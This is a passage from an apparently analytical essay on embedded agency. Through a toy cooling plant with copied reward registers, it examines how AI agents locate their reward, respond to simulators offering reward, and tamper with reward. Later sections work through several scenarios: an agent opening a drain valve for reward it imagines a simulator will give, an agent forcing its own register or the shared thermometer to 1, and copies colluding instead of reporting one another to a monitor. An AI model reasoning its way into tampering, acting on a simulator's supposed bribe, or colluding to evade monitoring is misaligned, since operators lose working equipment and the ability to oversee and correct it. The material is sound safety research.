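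The choice determines which program is best. Suppose that register 1 would hold 0.5 each minute and register 2 would hold 1, and that the program on machine 2 can give up its 1 to raise register 1 by 0.1. Compare two programs that behave identically until noon:

| Program | Register 1 | Register 2 | Score with a window on register 1 | Score with a window on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy works for its own register | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
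| Every copy works for register 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If the window is on register 1, the designers should install the second program, whose copy on machine 2 acts to increase the reward in register 1 even though it never reads that register. Orseau and Ring note that the utility function need not appear anywhere in the program it selects. An agent that believes its reward is the number in its own register can thus be as good as any other by the designers' standard before the copying and worse than its rival afterwards, even though its beliefs stay the same.

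A window that follows a pattern gives yet another result. Suppose u is 1 as long as the heart exists, and each machine has an independent 1% chance of failing each day. If only the heart in machine 1 counts, it has about a 37% chance of lasting 100 days, and a copy in machine 2 doesn't change that. If the heart counts in either machine, the copy raises the chance to about 60%.

A window that contains only a register also favours a program that forces the register to 1 while the hall overheats. Soares makes the same objection to any score based only on what an agent observes, and argues that an evaluator has to look at what the agent causes.

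Orseau and Ring limit the length of the program but not of u, so u's window can be register 617 or the whole plant without counting toward the limit. That is reasonable for designers who know which machine they are installing the program on. An agent that has to learn what it is rewarded for must consider many candidates for u, each with its own window. Under a description-length prior, the pointer to that window adds to the candidate's length and so lowers its prior probability.

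### Giving weight to every mind-state

Leuenberger avoids choosing a window. He combines Orseau and Ring's model with Hutter's method of locating an observer in a computed universe, and treats an agent's policy and experience as one thing, which he calls a mind-state. For the plant's agent, the mind-state would be the entire contents of a machine's memory. A universal computer running a random program prints a sequence of mind-states. The agent knows its present state, a, but not its position in the sequence, so it has self-locating uncertainty from the start.

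The weight w(b | a) of another mind-state b is the expected number of times that b appears in the sequence, given that a appears in it. Positions that take more bits to describe count for less. The total value of being in state a is then

V(a) = Σ_b w(b | a) × u(b).

Leuenberger derives that w(b | a) equals 2^(−K(b|a)) up to a constant factor, where K(b|a) is the length of the shortest program that outputs b when given a. The shorter the program needed to compute one state from another, the more the second state matters to an agent in the first.

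At 12:03 the plant's two machines are in the same mind-state, so the sum has one term for both of them. After 12:05 there are two states, one with a 1 in its latest record and one with a 0. Both are easy to compute from the earlier shared state, so they get similar weights, much as they do for a copy-centred agent. The sum also includes the mind-states of unrelated agents, and Leuenberger uses this to ask whether egoism or utilitarianism is more rational. Utilitarianism is more rational if other agents' states have weights close to those of one's own later states, and egoism is if their weights are near zero.

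He applies the same weights to the philosopher Derek Parfit's teleporter, which scans a traveller's body while taking it apart and builds a replica on Mars. He divides the expected weight of the traveller's mind-state the day after the trip by the weight it would have had without the trip. Teleportation is an acceptable way to travel if this ratio is near 1 and equivalent to suicide if it is near 0. If moving the plant's agent to another machine adds three bits to the shortest program that computes its later state from its earlier one, the ratio is about 1/8.

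However, a formula that is correct only up to an unknown constant factor can't determine whether a copy should have full or half weight, since the two differ by one bit. Leuenberger suggests that researchers could remove the ambiguity by agreeing on one computing mechanism, which would leave the choice of reference machine to convention.

Oddly, the dependence on description length also means that the average weight a person should give to synthetic minds approaches zero as those minds become harder to extract from their devices. Leuenberger suggests that engineers could deliberately build such devices so that people could exploit the minds on them. By this reasoning, scrambling machine 2's memory would make its rewards matter less, even if its program ran exactly as before.

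He expects a utility function that favours one agent to be longer than one that treats all agents alike, because it must contain information that identifies the agent. Similarly, with 1,024 machines, "the numbers in all the registers" would be about ten bits shorter than "the number in register 617". This may give a designer a reason to prefer the first as a goal. It doesn't help an agent that is learning what it is rewarded for, because the agent has to predict the numbers it receives, and it can't do that from "all the registers" without adding a pointer to one register.

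### The bridge-rule problem

Orseau and Ring's equation starts from ρ, which already contains the designers' beliefs about the world. Soares objects that the equation therefore does little to explain how an agent inside the world should form such beliefs, a problem known as naturalized induction. A theory of naturalized induction would need to specify which worlds the agent considers, how to score what it learns, and what prior to use.

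Even identifying the worlds that contain the agent is difficult. Most computable worlds don't, and nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a world to contain an agent. Limiting the agent to worlds that take few computing steps makes the problem worse. Soares imagines a predictor that considers only worlds that take at most t steps per turn. Checking them takes the predictor more than t steps, so the world that runs it must take more than t steps too, and the predictor gives zero probability to its own existence. He also asks of any world that contains an agent, "how is the agent located in that environment?", but leaves the question open.

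A bridge rule is an attempt to answer it. Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013) gives the example of Cai, an agent that sees colours and lives in a world of black, white and grey tiles. Two hypotheses fit what Cai has seen. One has complicated physics and a simple link between tiles and colours, while the other has simpler physics and a more complicated link. We could choose between them with Hutter's rule, which adds the lengths of the two parts, but only if a bit in the bridge rule counts as much as a bit in the physics.

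*Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* warns that a framework for bridge rules might work for one kind of brain and then fail to predict what happens when the brain expands onto new hardware. Suppose the plant's agent believes that its reward is the charge in cell 40 of a particular type of memory board, and this rule fits a year of records. If the operator restores the agent from a backup onto a board with a different layout, the rule may point to an unrelated number. The rule "the number that this program reads as its reward" would still hold after the move, but the hypothesis would have to include a way to identify the program in two different physical forms.

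The world-state hypothesis also has to be connected to the agent's model of physics. Soares considers the goal of making as much diamond as possible, where diamond is defined as carbon atoms each bound to four others. An agent whose best physics is quantum mechanics has to find something in its model that corresponds to atoms, and the match may have many edge cases. Similarly, to interpret "the hall is below 25 °C", the agent has to identify air and temperature in a model that may contain neither as a basic term. A number in a memory cell may well be easier to identify, but adding a second machine doesn't make temperature any harder or easier to define.

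### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) try to do without bridge rules. In modern physics no observer has a privileged position, and they think the extra bits needed to single one out are a considerable drawback.

One reply is that an ideal predictor makes up for even a thousand extra bits after about a kilobyte of mistakes, but practical learners may need far longer. For one standard algorithm, the time needed to reach a given level of performance grows with the square of the uncertainty in bits, so going from 500 to 510 bits would take about 4% longer. But if the agent has to guess a password and gets a reward only for the correct one, the time grows exponentially, and ten more bits make the search about 1,024 times as long. A pointer to one machine among 1,024 takes ten bits, which could add a little learning time or a great deal, depending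 on whether the agent gets partial credit for being nearly right.

A hypothesis in their framework combines a set of possible physical states with a joint belief about those states and the outputs of computer programs. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the physical world runs. The agent knows its own source code, so it can locate itself by finding the inputs on which the world runs that code, without needing a pointer to a machine.

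This requires the agent to be uncertain about what programs output. If it were sure that 2 + 2 is 4, it would have to answer yes when asked whether the universe is running that sum, no matter what the universe was like. Kosoy and Appel represent this uncertainty with sets of probability distributions instead of a single distribution, somewhat as Weatherson does for Al's beliefs about who he is.

The agent's preferences must depend only on which computations the world runs and what they output. In Kosoy's example, an agent with no memory can see a red room or a green one. It matters whether the agent sees the red room, but not where the copy that sees it is. In the plant, two identical machines on one feed therefore count as one until 12:05, because they run the same program on the same inputs. After that, the world runs the program on two different histories, one with a 1 and one with a 0.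 A selfish agent of this kind would not care about a register that no copy of its program reads, whereas Orseau and Ring's u could count it.

The framework also requires that running more computations never makes things worse, which Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle. For an agent that cares only about its own observations, death is the worst outcome, and an additional copy is never a net loss. The principle allows several ways of combining copies, and Kosoy and Appel suggest taking the smallest loss among them rather than a sum.

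For simplicity, suppose that a copy's loss in a given minute is one minus its reward. After 12:05 the losses are 0 on machine 1 and 1 on machine 2. The smaller is 0, so the second machine makes no difference, although it halves the value of that minute for a copy-centred agent. Starting a thousand more machines with zeros in their registers would make no difference either. But an operator could satisfy the agent with very little effort. If register 1 held only 0.4, the loss would be 0.6, and starting a single copy with a 1 in its register would reduce the loss to 0 without improving anything on machine 1.

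Kosoy considers the conflict between monotonicity and human preferences the strongest objection to the framework. People can easily imagine outcomes worse than death, and every solution she knows of requires accepting something philosophically strange. Monotonicity would also prevent a designer from treating any reward, however low, as worse than not running the program.

### Embedded versions of AIXI

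Wyeth and Hutter stay closer to AIXI and study its most direct modification, which they call joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI predicts percepts (observations together with rewards) and treats its actions as coming from outside. Joint AIXI predicts both percepts and actions with one universal distribution, so the same rules can explain what the agent does and what it receives.

This can fail even in a very simple world. Suppose the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step and immediately receives the same number as its reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's beliefs give to the correct rewards falls towards zero, while ordinary AIXI's beliefs keep it above a fixed positive level. The failure requires an adversary to choose the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose them itself. Rescaling joint AIXI's beliefs so that the probabilities add up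 to 1 makes it learn every deterministic environment, but it is still unknown whether anything similar holds for random ones.

Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which uses an idealised device called a reflective oracle to reason about environments as powerful as itself, including ones that contain other agents like it. Its main limitation is that it still has unlimited computing power. They are less impressed by space-time embedding because they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful for understanding intelligence.

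In Joint AIXI, the world's rules cover the agent's actions but not its register. Each step of a history contains one action and one percept, which includes one reward. After 12:05, the plant's two machines would have two histories, and the formalism doesn't specify which rewards an agent at 11:59 should expect or add up. Wyeth and Hutter don't address duplicated reward.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) does consider copies, but in order to predict what they will do. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, and they predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Under a description-length prior, a universe with two similar agents is simpler than one with two unrelated agents, because a program can describe what the similar agents share once instead of twice. The agent therefore treats its own choice as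 evidence about what a similar agent will choose. Two identical copies playing the prisoner's dilemma can each expect the other to make the same choice, so they cooperate.

Suppose each of the plant's programs can give up 0.3 units to add 0.7 to the other machine's register. A program that ignores the similarity counts only the loss of 0.3. One that expects its copy to match its choice calculates a net gain of 0.4 and accepts. A copy-centred agent would also accept, but because it counts the 0.7 as partly its own reward. In the twins' game of Meulemans and colleagues, each copy cooperates for the sake of its own "personal reward". That game already gives each player its own reward, so it doesn't show whose reward the original agent should have been maximising.

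A newer model shows how much of AIXI's channel can be rebuilt inside the world. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, represent an agent as an automaton in a finite region of a larger computation such as a cellular automaton. They specify one set of cells for its inputs, one for its outputs and one for its internal state. They prove that if only the input cells can affect the internal state from outside, the automaton behaves like an ordinary agent with an ordinary channel. But every cell follows the same local rule, so an identical pattern elsewhere in the grid is an equally good agent. The list of cells is what picks out one of them, and it does the work of a pointer. (A reward among the inputs is optional in this model.)

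### A cost that AIXI already pays

An AIXI program that predicts the plant's rewards by simulating the plant must finish by reading a number from one of the simulated registers, so it needs a pointer even though AIXI's hypotheses appear to avoid one by being programs that print percepts. The instructions for finding that register are a bridge rule, and they count towards the program's length even if they aren't a separate part of it. With 1,024 identical machines and labels of equal length, these instructions include the same ten bits that Hutter's two-part code puts in s. A program such as "the reward is always 1" avoids the ten bits, but it describes no register and belongs to neither the signal hypothesis nor the world-state hypothesis.

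For an ideal predictor, putting the agent inside the world reveals a penalty in bits that was already there. The penalty applies to both beliefs about reward, so it barely changes the gap between them. A learner with limited time may face a larger penalty for the same bits, as in the password example, but would face it under either belief. Infra-Bayesian physicalism removes the pointer to a machine by starting from the agent's own source code, though it then needs a rule for combining the copies that run that code.

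The window is a different kind of problem because it concerns what counts as valuable, not what the agent will observe. Before the operator starts machine 2, a window on register 1 gives each history the same score as a window on every register the program reads. If the designer hasn't chosen between them, the goal is undefined from noon onwards, and the plant's records can't complete the definition.

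## Simulated copies and rewards chosen by the simulator

A spare machine in the plant's equipment room monitors the same hall as the first machine, but a simulated copy has no hall to monitor. The person running the simulation decides what the copy's register holds. The real plant's controller writes a 1 when the hall is below 25 °C, but the person running the simulation could have it write a 1 whenever the agent opens a particular valve.

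Some have proposed using this power as a defence against AI. An AI that had taken over the world might leave humanity alive if it suspected that it was in a simulation run by people who would reward mercy. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson, and notes that it later appears briefly in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture". Soares has argued that this defence won't work. But simulators with any other aim could use the same reasoning.

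### The credence at which the choice flips

Suppose someone wants the plant's agent to open a drain valve at noon for an hour, which would let the hall overheat. She has no access to the plant, but she can run copies of the agent's program in simulated plants. Each minute, she writes a 1 into a copy's register if the copy opened the valve and a 0 if it didn't. At noon, the copies and the real program have the same memories. Each believes the signal hypothesis and has some credence p that it is in a simulation. If p is high enough, opening the valve has the higher expected reward. All the programs, including the one in the real plant, then open it because they are identical and have the same inputs.

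With invented figures, the rewards for the hour are:

| Action | In the real plant | In a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the valve closed | 60 | 0 |
| Open the valve | 0 | 60 |

Keeping the valve closed is worth 60(1 − p) and opening it is worth 60p, so the agent opens the valve when p is above 1/2. At p = 0.4, keeping it closed is worth 36 and opening it is worth 24, so the agent keeps it closed. At p = 0.6 the values are reversed and the agent opens it.

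Rewards in the plant never exceed 1, so the simulator can't raise the reward for that hour, but she can keep rewarding the agent for longer. Suppose she will write a 1 every minute for a year if the agent opens the valve, and a 0 every minute if it doesn't. In the real plant, opening the valve still loses the agent only the 60 units of the first hour. Opening it is now better if 525,600p exceeds 60(1 − p), which happens when p is above 1 in 8,761, or about 0.01%. In general, if an action loses L units in the real plant and gains G units in the simulation, it is better to take it when p exceeds L/(L + G).

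The agent's credence that it is simulated, p, depends partly on the rule for self-locating credence. If the agent knows there is one real program and one simulated copy, equal credence makes p one half. Usually it won't know whether anyone is running simulations. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that someone is running 1,000 copies, p is about 1% under self-sampling and about 91% under self-indication, which gives more weight to worlds with more observers. The agent's choice depends on the rule if the simulator provides reward for an hour, but if she provides it for a year, the agent opens the valve under either rule.

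The real program never receives a message from the simulator, so it has to work out for itself that she exists and what she wants. Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Probable environment hacking*, point out that the direct harm comes from the agent's own model of distant superintelligences. They expect the attack to work by default if three conditions hold:

- The agent reasons about what causes its sense data.
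- It believes that distant superintelligences probably want something from our part of the universe, and that they treat their own choices as correlated with its model of those choices.
- Its preferences are of a kind that someone can exploit by changing its beliefs about its surroundings.

They advise trying to keep any AI short of a fully autonomous one from thinking about distant superintelligences at all. They also note that a simulator would prefer the agent to expect the simulations without having to run them. A capable agent should realise this too, and its suspicion that the simulator is bluffing lowers p.

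### The same offer to an agent that cares about the hall

An agent that holds the world-state hypothesis, and takes "the hall" to mean a room full of air, responds differently. A simulation contains no such room, so neither action has any value there. Keeping the valve closed is therefore worth 60(1 − p), and opening it is worth 0. Even if the agent is 99% confident that it is in a simulation, keeping the valve closed is worth 0.6, so it does that. It makes the same choice at any credence below 100%, however long the simulator promises to provide reward.

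Matolcsi (2024) makes a related point in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, using a story about an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Humanity must either fight a neighbouring alien civilisation or give in to its demands, and asks the oracle which choice the president will approve of ten years later. The oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation that needs little compute because it contains only the oracle, and that the beings running it have values closer to the aliens'. Those beings would show it an approving president if it advised giving in, so it gives that advice.

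Matolcsi thinks the humans' biggest mistake was to ask for the probability of an observation. They cared about the outcome, and far more depends on the decision in the real world than in a small simulation. He applies the same reasoning to himself. He thinks there is a decent chance that he is in a simulation and will soon see a message in the sky thanking him for his work. But he would refuse a $100 bet on it, because the money would be worthless to him if his simulation were about to end.

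The world-state agent loses this protection if it defines the hall more loosely. If a computed temperature counts as the hall's temperature, the simulator can keep the computed hall cool while the valve is open, and the agent's choice changes at the same credence as before. The same happens if "the hall" means whatever causes the thermometer readings, because in a simulation that cause is the simulator's program. Yudkowsky and colleagues are mainly concerned with preferences of this kind, such as those of an AI that identifies its programmers as the cause of the keystrokes it senses and tries to do what they really want.

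A suggested partial safeguard is a check that depends on a direct input rather than on the agent's beliefs about what caused that input. For example, the plant could have a stop switch that the agent must obey whatever it believes about its surroundings, and the operator can always press the real switch. This doesn't make the signal hypothesis safe, because an agent that maximises its signal acts on predictions of future inputs, and simulators can influence those predictions.

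Simulations can also change the odds between the two beliefs, which identical hardware on one feed did not. Start from the plant's 8 to 1 in favour of the world-state hypothesis, and let s be the agent's initial credence that it has been in a simulation since its first minute. The agent has received a reward of 1 many thousands of times. If reward required real cold air, a program in a simulation could never have received a 1, so the record rules out the combination of the world-state hypothesis and a simulation. The signal hypothesis fits the record in both places. The odds in favour of the world-state hypothesis therefore fall to 8(1 − s) to 1, which is 4 to 1 if s is one half and even if s is seven eighths. (A simulation that began from a saved memory would have no such effect until its first reward, since the earlier rewards came from the real plant.)

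With s at one half, the agent ends up 80% confident that it is rewarded for cool air. The other 20% is split equally between the signal hypothesis in the real plant and the signal hypothesis in a simulation. A 10% credence in a simulation is too low for the agent to open the valve for the hour's reward, but hundreds of times higher than it needs to be for the year's reward. The agent would therefore open the valve for the year's reward even though it mostly believes the world-state hypothesis.

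Simulated copies leave the signal hypothesis intact and may even strengthen it, but they change who controls the signal. An agent that thinks it may be in a simulation has to consider what reward the simulator will write as well as what the controller will. A year of reward from the simulator can matter more than the controller's reward even if a simulation is very unlikely.

### Simulators inside the universal prior

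In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that simulators could also influence Solomonoff induction. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the steps. Very short programs can compute universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of them. Each program needs a rule for reading its output from the universe it computes, such as sampling one cell of a grid at regular intervals. Beings who discovered that their universe was simple could guess the likeliest rules and take control of the cells those rules would read. They would first make the cells reproduce the data that someone in another universe was trying to predict, so that their program gained weight in that person's predictions. Then they would change the output when that person faced an important decision.

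For the plant's agent, the data are its observations and rewards, and the altered output would be a prediction of high reward for opening the valve. This can happen without anyone running a copy of the agent in our universe, because an ideal learner gives weight to the simulators' program whether or not their universe exists.

Xu estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a simple cellular automaton. The rules, a starting pattern from which intelligent life could develop, and a method of reading cells might take 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Xu thinks anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes is reasonable. Hutter guessed that describing present-day physics takes about 160,000 bits. But the simulators' program also needs bits to describe our physics, because it has to single out our universe among all those the simulators might imitate.

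The simulators' hypothesis may need fewer bits for its pointer, the part that specifies where the data comes from. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) more or less reduces the problem to whether the simulators' physics takes more bits than a pointer to our planet and to the predictor on it. A hypothesis about the real world has to pick out one sensor from all the places where data could come from, including the insides of stars. Simulators would only imitate decision-makers, so their hypothesis doesn't have to specify most of that pointer.

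Existing estimates are too rough to settle which is longer. Hutter's index for one person, starting from all the stars that have ever existed, takes 111 bits. Xu's figure of 128 bits for the simulators' universe is 17 bits longer, so the agent's credence that it is in a simulation is about 1 in 131,000. That is too low for even a year of reward to change its choice. But at the bottom of Xu's range, 10 bytes or 80 bits, the simulators' universe is 31 bits shorter than Hutter's index, and the agent is almost certain that it is in a simulation. At the top, 8,000 bits, its credence is negligible. Changing the reference machine could shift the result by as much again, and simulators could concentrate on learners whose reference machine gives the simulators' universe a shorter description.

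A reviewer commenting under Xu's article attributes the problem to bridge rules, arguing that the attack threatens any sufficiently powerful agent whose hypotheses refer directly to its own observations. For such an agent, the true hypothesis needs many bits to explain why the agent is at this particular place, while the simulators' hypothesis needs few. The reviewer thinks any robust defence will probably have to get rid of such hypotheses, which infra-Bayesian physicalism tries to do. Another commenter found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this kind. But capping confidence at 95% wouldn't protect the plant's agent, whose choice changes at 50% confidence for an hour's reward and at about 0.01% for a year's.

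### Costs, rivals and bounded learners

Simulating other worlds takes computing power that the simulators could use for something else they value. Xu replies that much of the computing power needed is fixed and there are many worlds to influence, so the effort might still be worthwhile. Yudkowsky and colleagues similarly weigh the resources the simulations use against everything a captured AI might later control. On either view, a cooling plant is a poor target. If simulators devoted only one run in a thousand to decisions like this one, the simulation hypothesis would take another ten bits to specify.

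The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more basic difficulty in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). The universal prior is uncomputable, so nobody in a computable universe can use it, and simulators in such a universe can't simulate anyone who does. They could only study people who use some practical approximation. But a practical method would favour fast programs, and a program that computes an entire universe before producing any output is extremely slow. Simulators might therefore be able to influence the universal prior, which they can't predict, but not the practical approximations that they can predict.

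A commenter replied that someone can influence a process without reproducing it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how it will decide whom to trust without reproducing the government. Nostalgebraist was not convinced that a rough approximation is good enough here, because the simulators also have to predict their own behaviour.

The speed prior favors fast programs by adding a penalty equal to the logarithm of the running time. A program that takes 2^40 times as many steps as a rival is penalized 40 bits more, which would more than cancel the 31-bit lead in the example above. Xu cautions that very fast simulators might still dominate, and reports Evan Hubinger's argument that a fast program can run a search that finds slower, malign ones.

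These objections are strongest against the version of the argument that relies on the universal prior. Matolcsi's version doesn't need that prior. A bounded agent that has read about simulations can, like a person, assign a credence to being in one without running any of the programs involved. If the simulator rewards the agent for a year, doubts about the argument protect the agent only if they lower that credence below about 0.01%.

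Rewards from rival simulators could also cancel out. Suppose the agent has a 30% credence that it is in a simulation that rewards opening the valve and a 30% credence that it is in one that gives the same reward for keeping it closed. Its choice then depends only on the 60 units in the real plant. But if all the simulators keep giving rewards for a year, the two credences have to be almost equal for this to hold. The agent opens the valve if the first exceeds the second by as little as 0.005 percentage points.

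Xu doubts that the simulators' influence would cancel out. A universe's weight falls exponentially with its complexity, so one simple universe might dominate any given decision. Even 100 equally weighted rivals could each act with a 1% chance, which Xu says would give each a hundredth of the resources in expectation. But an agent seems to have no reason to expect simulators to prefer an open drain valve to a closed one, and if it has no view, its two credences should be equal. This reply is weaker for choices about power, because Matolcsi suggests that all simulators share an interest in having us hand control to an AI that works out their values and serves them.

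An agent might also learn from experience that it isn't in a simulation where someone intervenes. Wyeth argues that it should eventually conclude this, because important moments will keep passing without any intervention. If the agent starts with even odds of being in such a simulation, and simulators would visibly intervene in one important decision out of ten, its credence that it is in one falls below 1 in 8,761 after 87 uneventful decisions. But Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, points out that simulators can end a run after they have intervened and start again from an untouched copy of the world. The simulations then keep their weight in the agent's credence, however long the real world runs normally.

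A different defence is a policy of keeping the valve closed whatever the agent believes about simulations. A simulator who understood this policy would have no reason to run any. A commenter under Wyeth's post suggests that the problem may therefore lie more in decision theory than in the prior. Another objects that an agent has to get its picture of the situation from somewhere, and can't decide to ignore its own beliefs. The plant's agent has no such policy. At noon it treats the number of simulations as fixed and picks the action with the higher expected signal.

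Wyeth used to think the argument contained an obvious logical flaw, but no longer does. He still guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice.'" For it to be malign, the simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have plenty of computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care a great deal about influencing other universes.

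### Distant incentives for reward-seeking models

Trained models could face a version of the same choice. OpenAI describes a model as reward-seeking if it represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader might be a reward model in training, an evaluation grader in testing or a monitor in deployment. The developer normally controls all three. A distant incentive would come from someone else, such as a simulator, or a person who might later restore a saved copy of the model and reward it for its earlier behaviour.

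OpenAI's definition leaves open whether a model would respond to distant incentives, but there is some reason to expect training to discourage this. Only scores from the developer's grader change the model during training. If the model acts on an imagined offer from a simulator and its score drops, training makes that behaviour less likely. However, this correction applies only when acting on the imagined offer lowers the score during training. A model that expected simulators to care only about rare, important decisions might never act on that belief while the developer was scoring it.

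How far into the future a model values reward also matters. A model that cares only about its score on the current task is like the plant's agent when the simulator provides reward for an hour, and would change its behaviour only if it thought it was more likely than not to be in a simulation. A model that values reward over a long future might change its behaviour even if it thought this was very unlikely.

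Developers can compete with distant simulators because they already run their models in simulated settings. Suppose the plant's agent has a 1% credence that it is in the real plant, 98% that it is in one of the company's hour-long tests, which reward a closed valve, and 1% that it is in a distant simulation that rewards an open one. If the distant simulator gives reward for only an hour, keeping the valve closed has an expected reward of 59.4 units and opening it has 0.6. But if she gives reward for a year, opening the valve gains 5,256 expected units in her simulation and loses 59.4 elsewhere. The company would have to make its tests last much longer to match her.

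## Whether ambiguity deters or redirects interference with reward

The plant's agent, like a simulator, could write a 1 into the register, and under the signal hypothesis it would gain from doing so. Everitt and Hutter ask whether sufficiently intelligent agents inevitably find such shortcuts. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), argue that the answer depends on what the agent maximises.

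They imagine a device, the delusion box, that sits between the world and the agent's inputs. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a program to the box. The box runs the program on whatever the world outputs and passes the result to the agent as its observation. The first program changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with any other, including one that ignores the world. Ring and Orseau compare four agents:

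- The reinforcement-learning agent maximises reward. It has the box replace the reward with 1 and leave the rest of the observation alone, so it can still see what is going on around it.
- The goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations satisfy a goal, and scores more for reaching the goal early. It has the box produce the shortest string of observations that qualifies.
- The prediction-seeking agent scores for each observation it predicts correctly. It has the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict.
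- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible. It avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from output that it wrote itself.

The reinforcement-learning agent will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be that confidence and r the average reward it would get without using the box. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Not using it gives at most Pr + (1 − P), which assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r), and may do so at lower confidence. For a hall that is cool 90% of the time, this threshold is about 91%.

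The number of copies does not appear in this formula. Each copy's input passes through its own box, so 1,024 programs could each send their box the instruction "replace my reward with 1" and receive a 1.

### Naming a register and reaching one

The plant's registers are physical, so the agent needs access to one before it can change it. Suppose the cooling fails and all 1,024 machines on the feed are due to receive 0 for 60 minutes. Forcing a register to 1 for that time would gain 60 units for the program that reads it. If the agent's only tool is a service account that can write to register 617, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being on the right machine, so its expected gain is about 0.06 units. If using the account means losing one unit, the agent does better not to use it.

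But an instruction to write to cell 40 of local memory changes cell 40 of whichever machine runs it, because each machine's wiring directs the write to its own memory. The agent can issue that instruction without knowing which machine it is on, just as someone who doesn't know which of two identical rooms she is in can still switch on the light. So the agent expects the full 60 units.

Ambiguity therefore lowers the expected gain only when the register is out of the acting machine's reach. That could happen if the company moved all the reward registers to a rack at head office and hid which one belonged to which machine. An agent with write access to the rack could still find its own register by experiment. During a hot spell it writes 1 to half the registers and checks whether its reward changes. Each test halves the number of candidates, so ten tests are enough, one for each bit of the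 pointer. All 1,024 programs can search at the same time, because after each test a program writes only to the registers that could still be its own.

A backup is harder to reach, because the restored program's register may be on a machine that the company hasn't bought yet. Changing the number before the nightly save achieves nothing, since the controller will overwrite it within a minute of restoration. A note in memory that reads "on waking, set your own register to 1" would work on any machine that let the program write to that register.

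If the agent can't search, its best choice depends on c, the reward it gives up to alter one register. Altering k of the 1,024 registers has an expected net gain of k(60/1,024 − c). If c is 1, each alteration loses reward on average, so the agent makes none. If c is 0.01, each alteration gains reward on average, so the agent does best by altering all 1,024, for an expected net gain of about 50 units. Hiding one register among many can therefore lead the agent to interfere with every machine instead of just one.

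The agent could also tamper with the thermometer that the registers share. Taping a single cold pack to it would set every register to 1, giving the agent the full 60 units with only one alteration, whichever machine it is on. A company that protected individual registers by making them hard to tell apart would therefore give the agent a reason to interfere with the equipment they share.

### When every copy makes the same choice

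Identical programs with identical inputs do the same thing, so either all 1,024 alter their registers or none do. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should take this into account. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, causal decision theory rates an action by what it causes and treats the agent's choice as independent of anyone else's. Evidential decision theory picks the action that would be the best news for the agent to learn it had taken.

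Suppose a program can raise its reward from 0.9 to 1 a minute by altering its own register. The operator has a 0.1% chance of noticing each altered register, and if she notices any, she switches off every machine for good. A program running on only one machine should take the risk, because its expected reward is 0.999 a minute, which is more than 0.9. If all 1,024 copies alter their registers, the chance that she notices none of them is 0.999^1,024, or about 36%.

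An evidential agent expects the others to choose as it does, so it compares 0.36 for altering its register with 0.9 for leaving it alone, and leaves it alone. A causal agent takes the other 1,023 choices as given. If the others leave their registers alone, altering its own yields 0.999 rather than 0.9. If the others alter theirs, it yields 0.359 rather than 0.323. Altering is better either way, so every causal agent does it and each ends up with 0.36, as in a prisoner's dilemma with 1,024 players. Copying therefore deters only the evidential agents here.

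The result is reversed if each program can write only to a neighbour's register. Suppose the machines are arranged in a ring, and the company blocks each program from its own register but not from the next machine's. During a hot minute, a program that writes a 1 to the next register loses 0.1 units, and its neighbour gains 1. The block therefore stops a causal agent, which counts only the loss, but not an evidential agent, which expects the machine behind it to write too if it does, for a net gain of 0.9.

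The copies need not be exact for this to work. If the machine behind makes the same choice with probability q, then choosing to write raises the agent's chance of receiving a 1 by 2q − 1. This exceeds the 0.1 the agent loses by writing when q is above 0.55, so programs that diverged months ago might still be similar enough. Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents can resemble one another because they share an origin, such as the same base model, or because they arrived separately at similar solutions. Their agents can learn about these similarities without reading one another's code. However, their proofs about how these agents end up behaving assume that the true universe is among the hypotheses the agents consider.

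Correlation also complicates the choice of whether to use the service account for register 617. A causal agent that is sure the other copies will use the account has no reason to take a loss by using it too. If it is sure they won't, it has a reason to use the account whenever the loss is below 0.06 units. When the loss is that small, identical programs that share either belief will all do the opposite of what they expected, so neither belief can be right. An evidential agent compares 0.06 with the loss. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* proposes thinking of oneself as all one's copies at once. On that view, the agent needs no probability of being on machine 617. It weighs a gain of 60 units for one copy against the loss to all 1,024, which is an equivalent comparison.

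A company might hope to have the copies watch one another, for instance by rewarding each program for reporting a neighbour. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen doubts that advanced agents would reliably oversee a more advanced one. The more advanced agent could offer to secure maximal reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. Copies that reasoned evidentially could reach the same arrangement without an offer, since a program that reports its neighbour should expect its other neighbour to report it. Copies that reasoned causally would report their neighbours for the reward.

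### Making copies to gain reward

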